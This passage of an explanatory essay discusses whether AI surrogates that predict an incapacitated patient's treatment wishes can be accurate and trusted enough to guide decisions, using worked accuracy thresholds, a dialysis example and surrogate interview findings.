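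In October 2025, Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reported that no hospital had yet used an AI surrogate. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, was taking the first steps towards a pilot at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. Accuracy may not be the only obstacle. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that existing models ignore setting, timing and the patient's relationships, and that developers need to design them for time-sensitive decisions, such as those after a severe brain injury.

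### When accuracy can justify acting for someone

A forecast that is right 70% of the time could be good enough for an unconscious patient but unacceptable for one who is awake and able to decide. Suppose surrogates would choose correctly for 60 out of 100 unconscious patients and a program for 70. Using the program would give ten more patients the treatment they would have chosen. If the same patients were awake and able to decide, doctors could ask them. Relying on the program instead would give 30 of them a treatment they didn't want, and would take the decision away from all 100.

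Average accuracy doesn't settle what to do for a particular patient, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose letting someone die who wanted to live is three times as bad as keeping someone alive who wanted to die. If *p* is the probability that a patient would refuse treatment, withholding it is the better choice only if:

$$p > 3 \times (1-p)$$

That requires *p* to be above 75%. If the program's estimate is 70%, the doctors should treat her, even though it predicts that she would refuse. They also need to know that about 70 of every 100 patients with this forecast would refuse, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Sharadin likewise expects the required confidence to vary with the severity of the patient's condition and the other evidence available. He suggests that when two treatments are medically equal and nobody knows anything else about the patient's wishes, any forecast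 better than chance might be enough. Language models make such thresholds harder to apply because they can sound just as confident when they have little evidence, as Earp and colleagues warn.

Someone also has to be able to notice when a patient is an exception, and her reasons matter most for this. Suppose a woman's records suggest that she would refuse dialysis, and until recently she would have. Her sister knows that she wanted to refuse only to spare her husband the work of looking after her, and that he died last month. The sister can correct the forecast, but only if doctors let the family's objections override it. Even an advisory forecast might be hard for doctors to resist. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that courts rank substituted judgment above best interests, so doctors may feel bound by a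 forecast of what the patient would choose.

A predictor's accuracy matters only to people who accept that they should do what the patient would have chosen. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for an incapacitated patient, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient.
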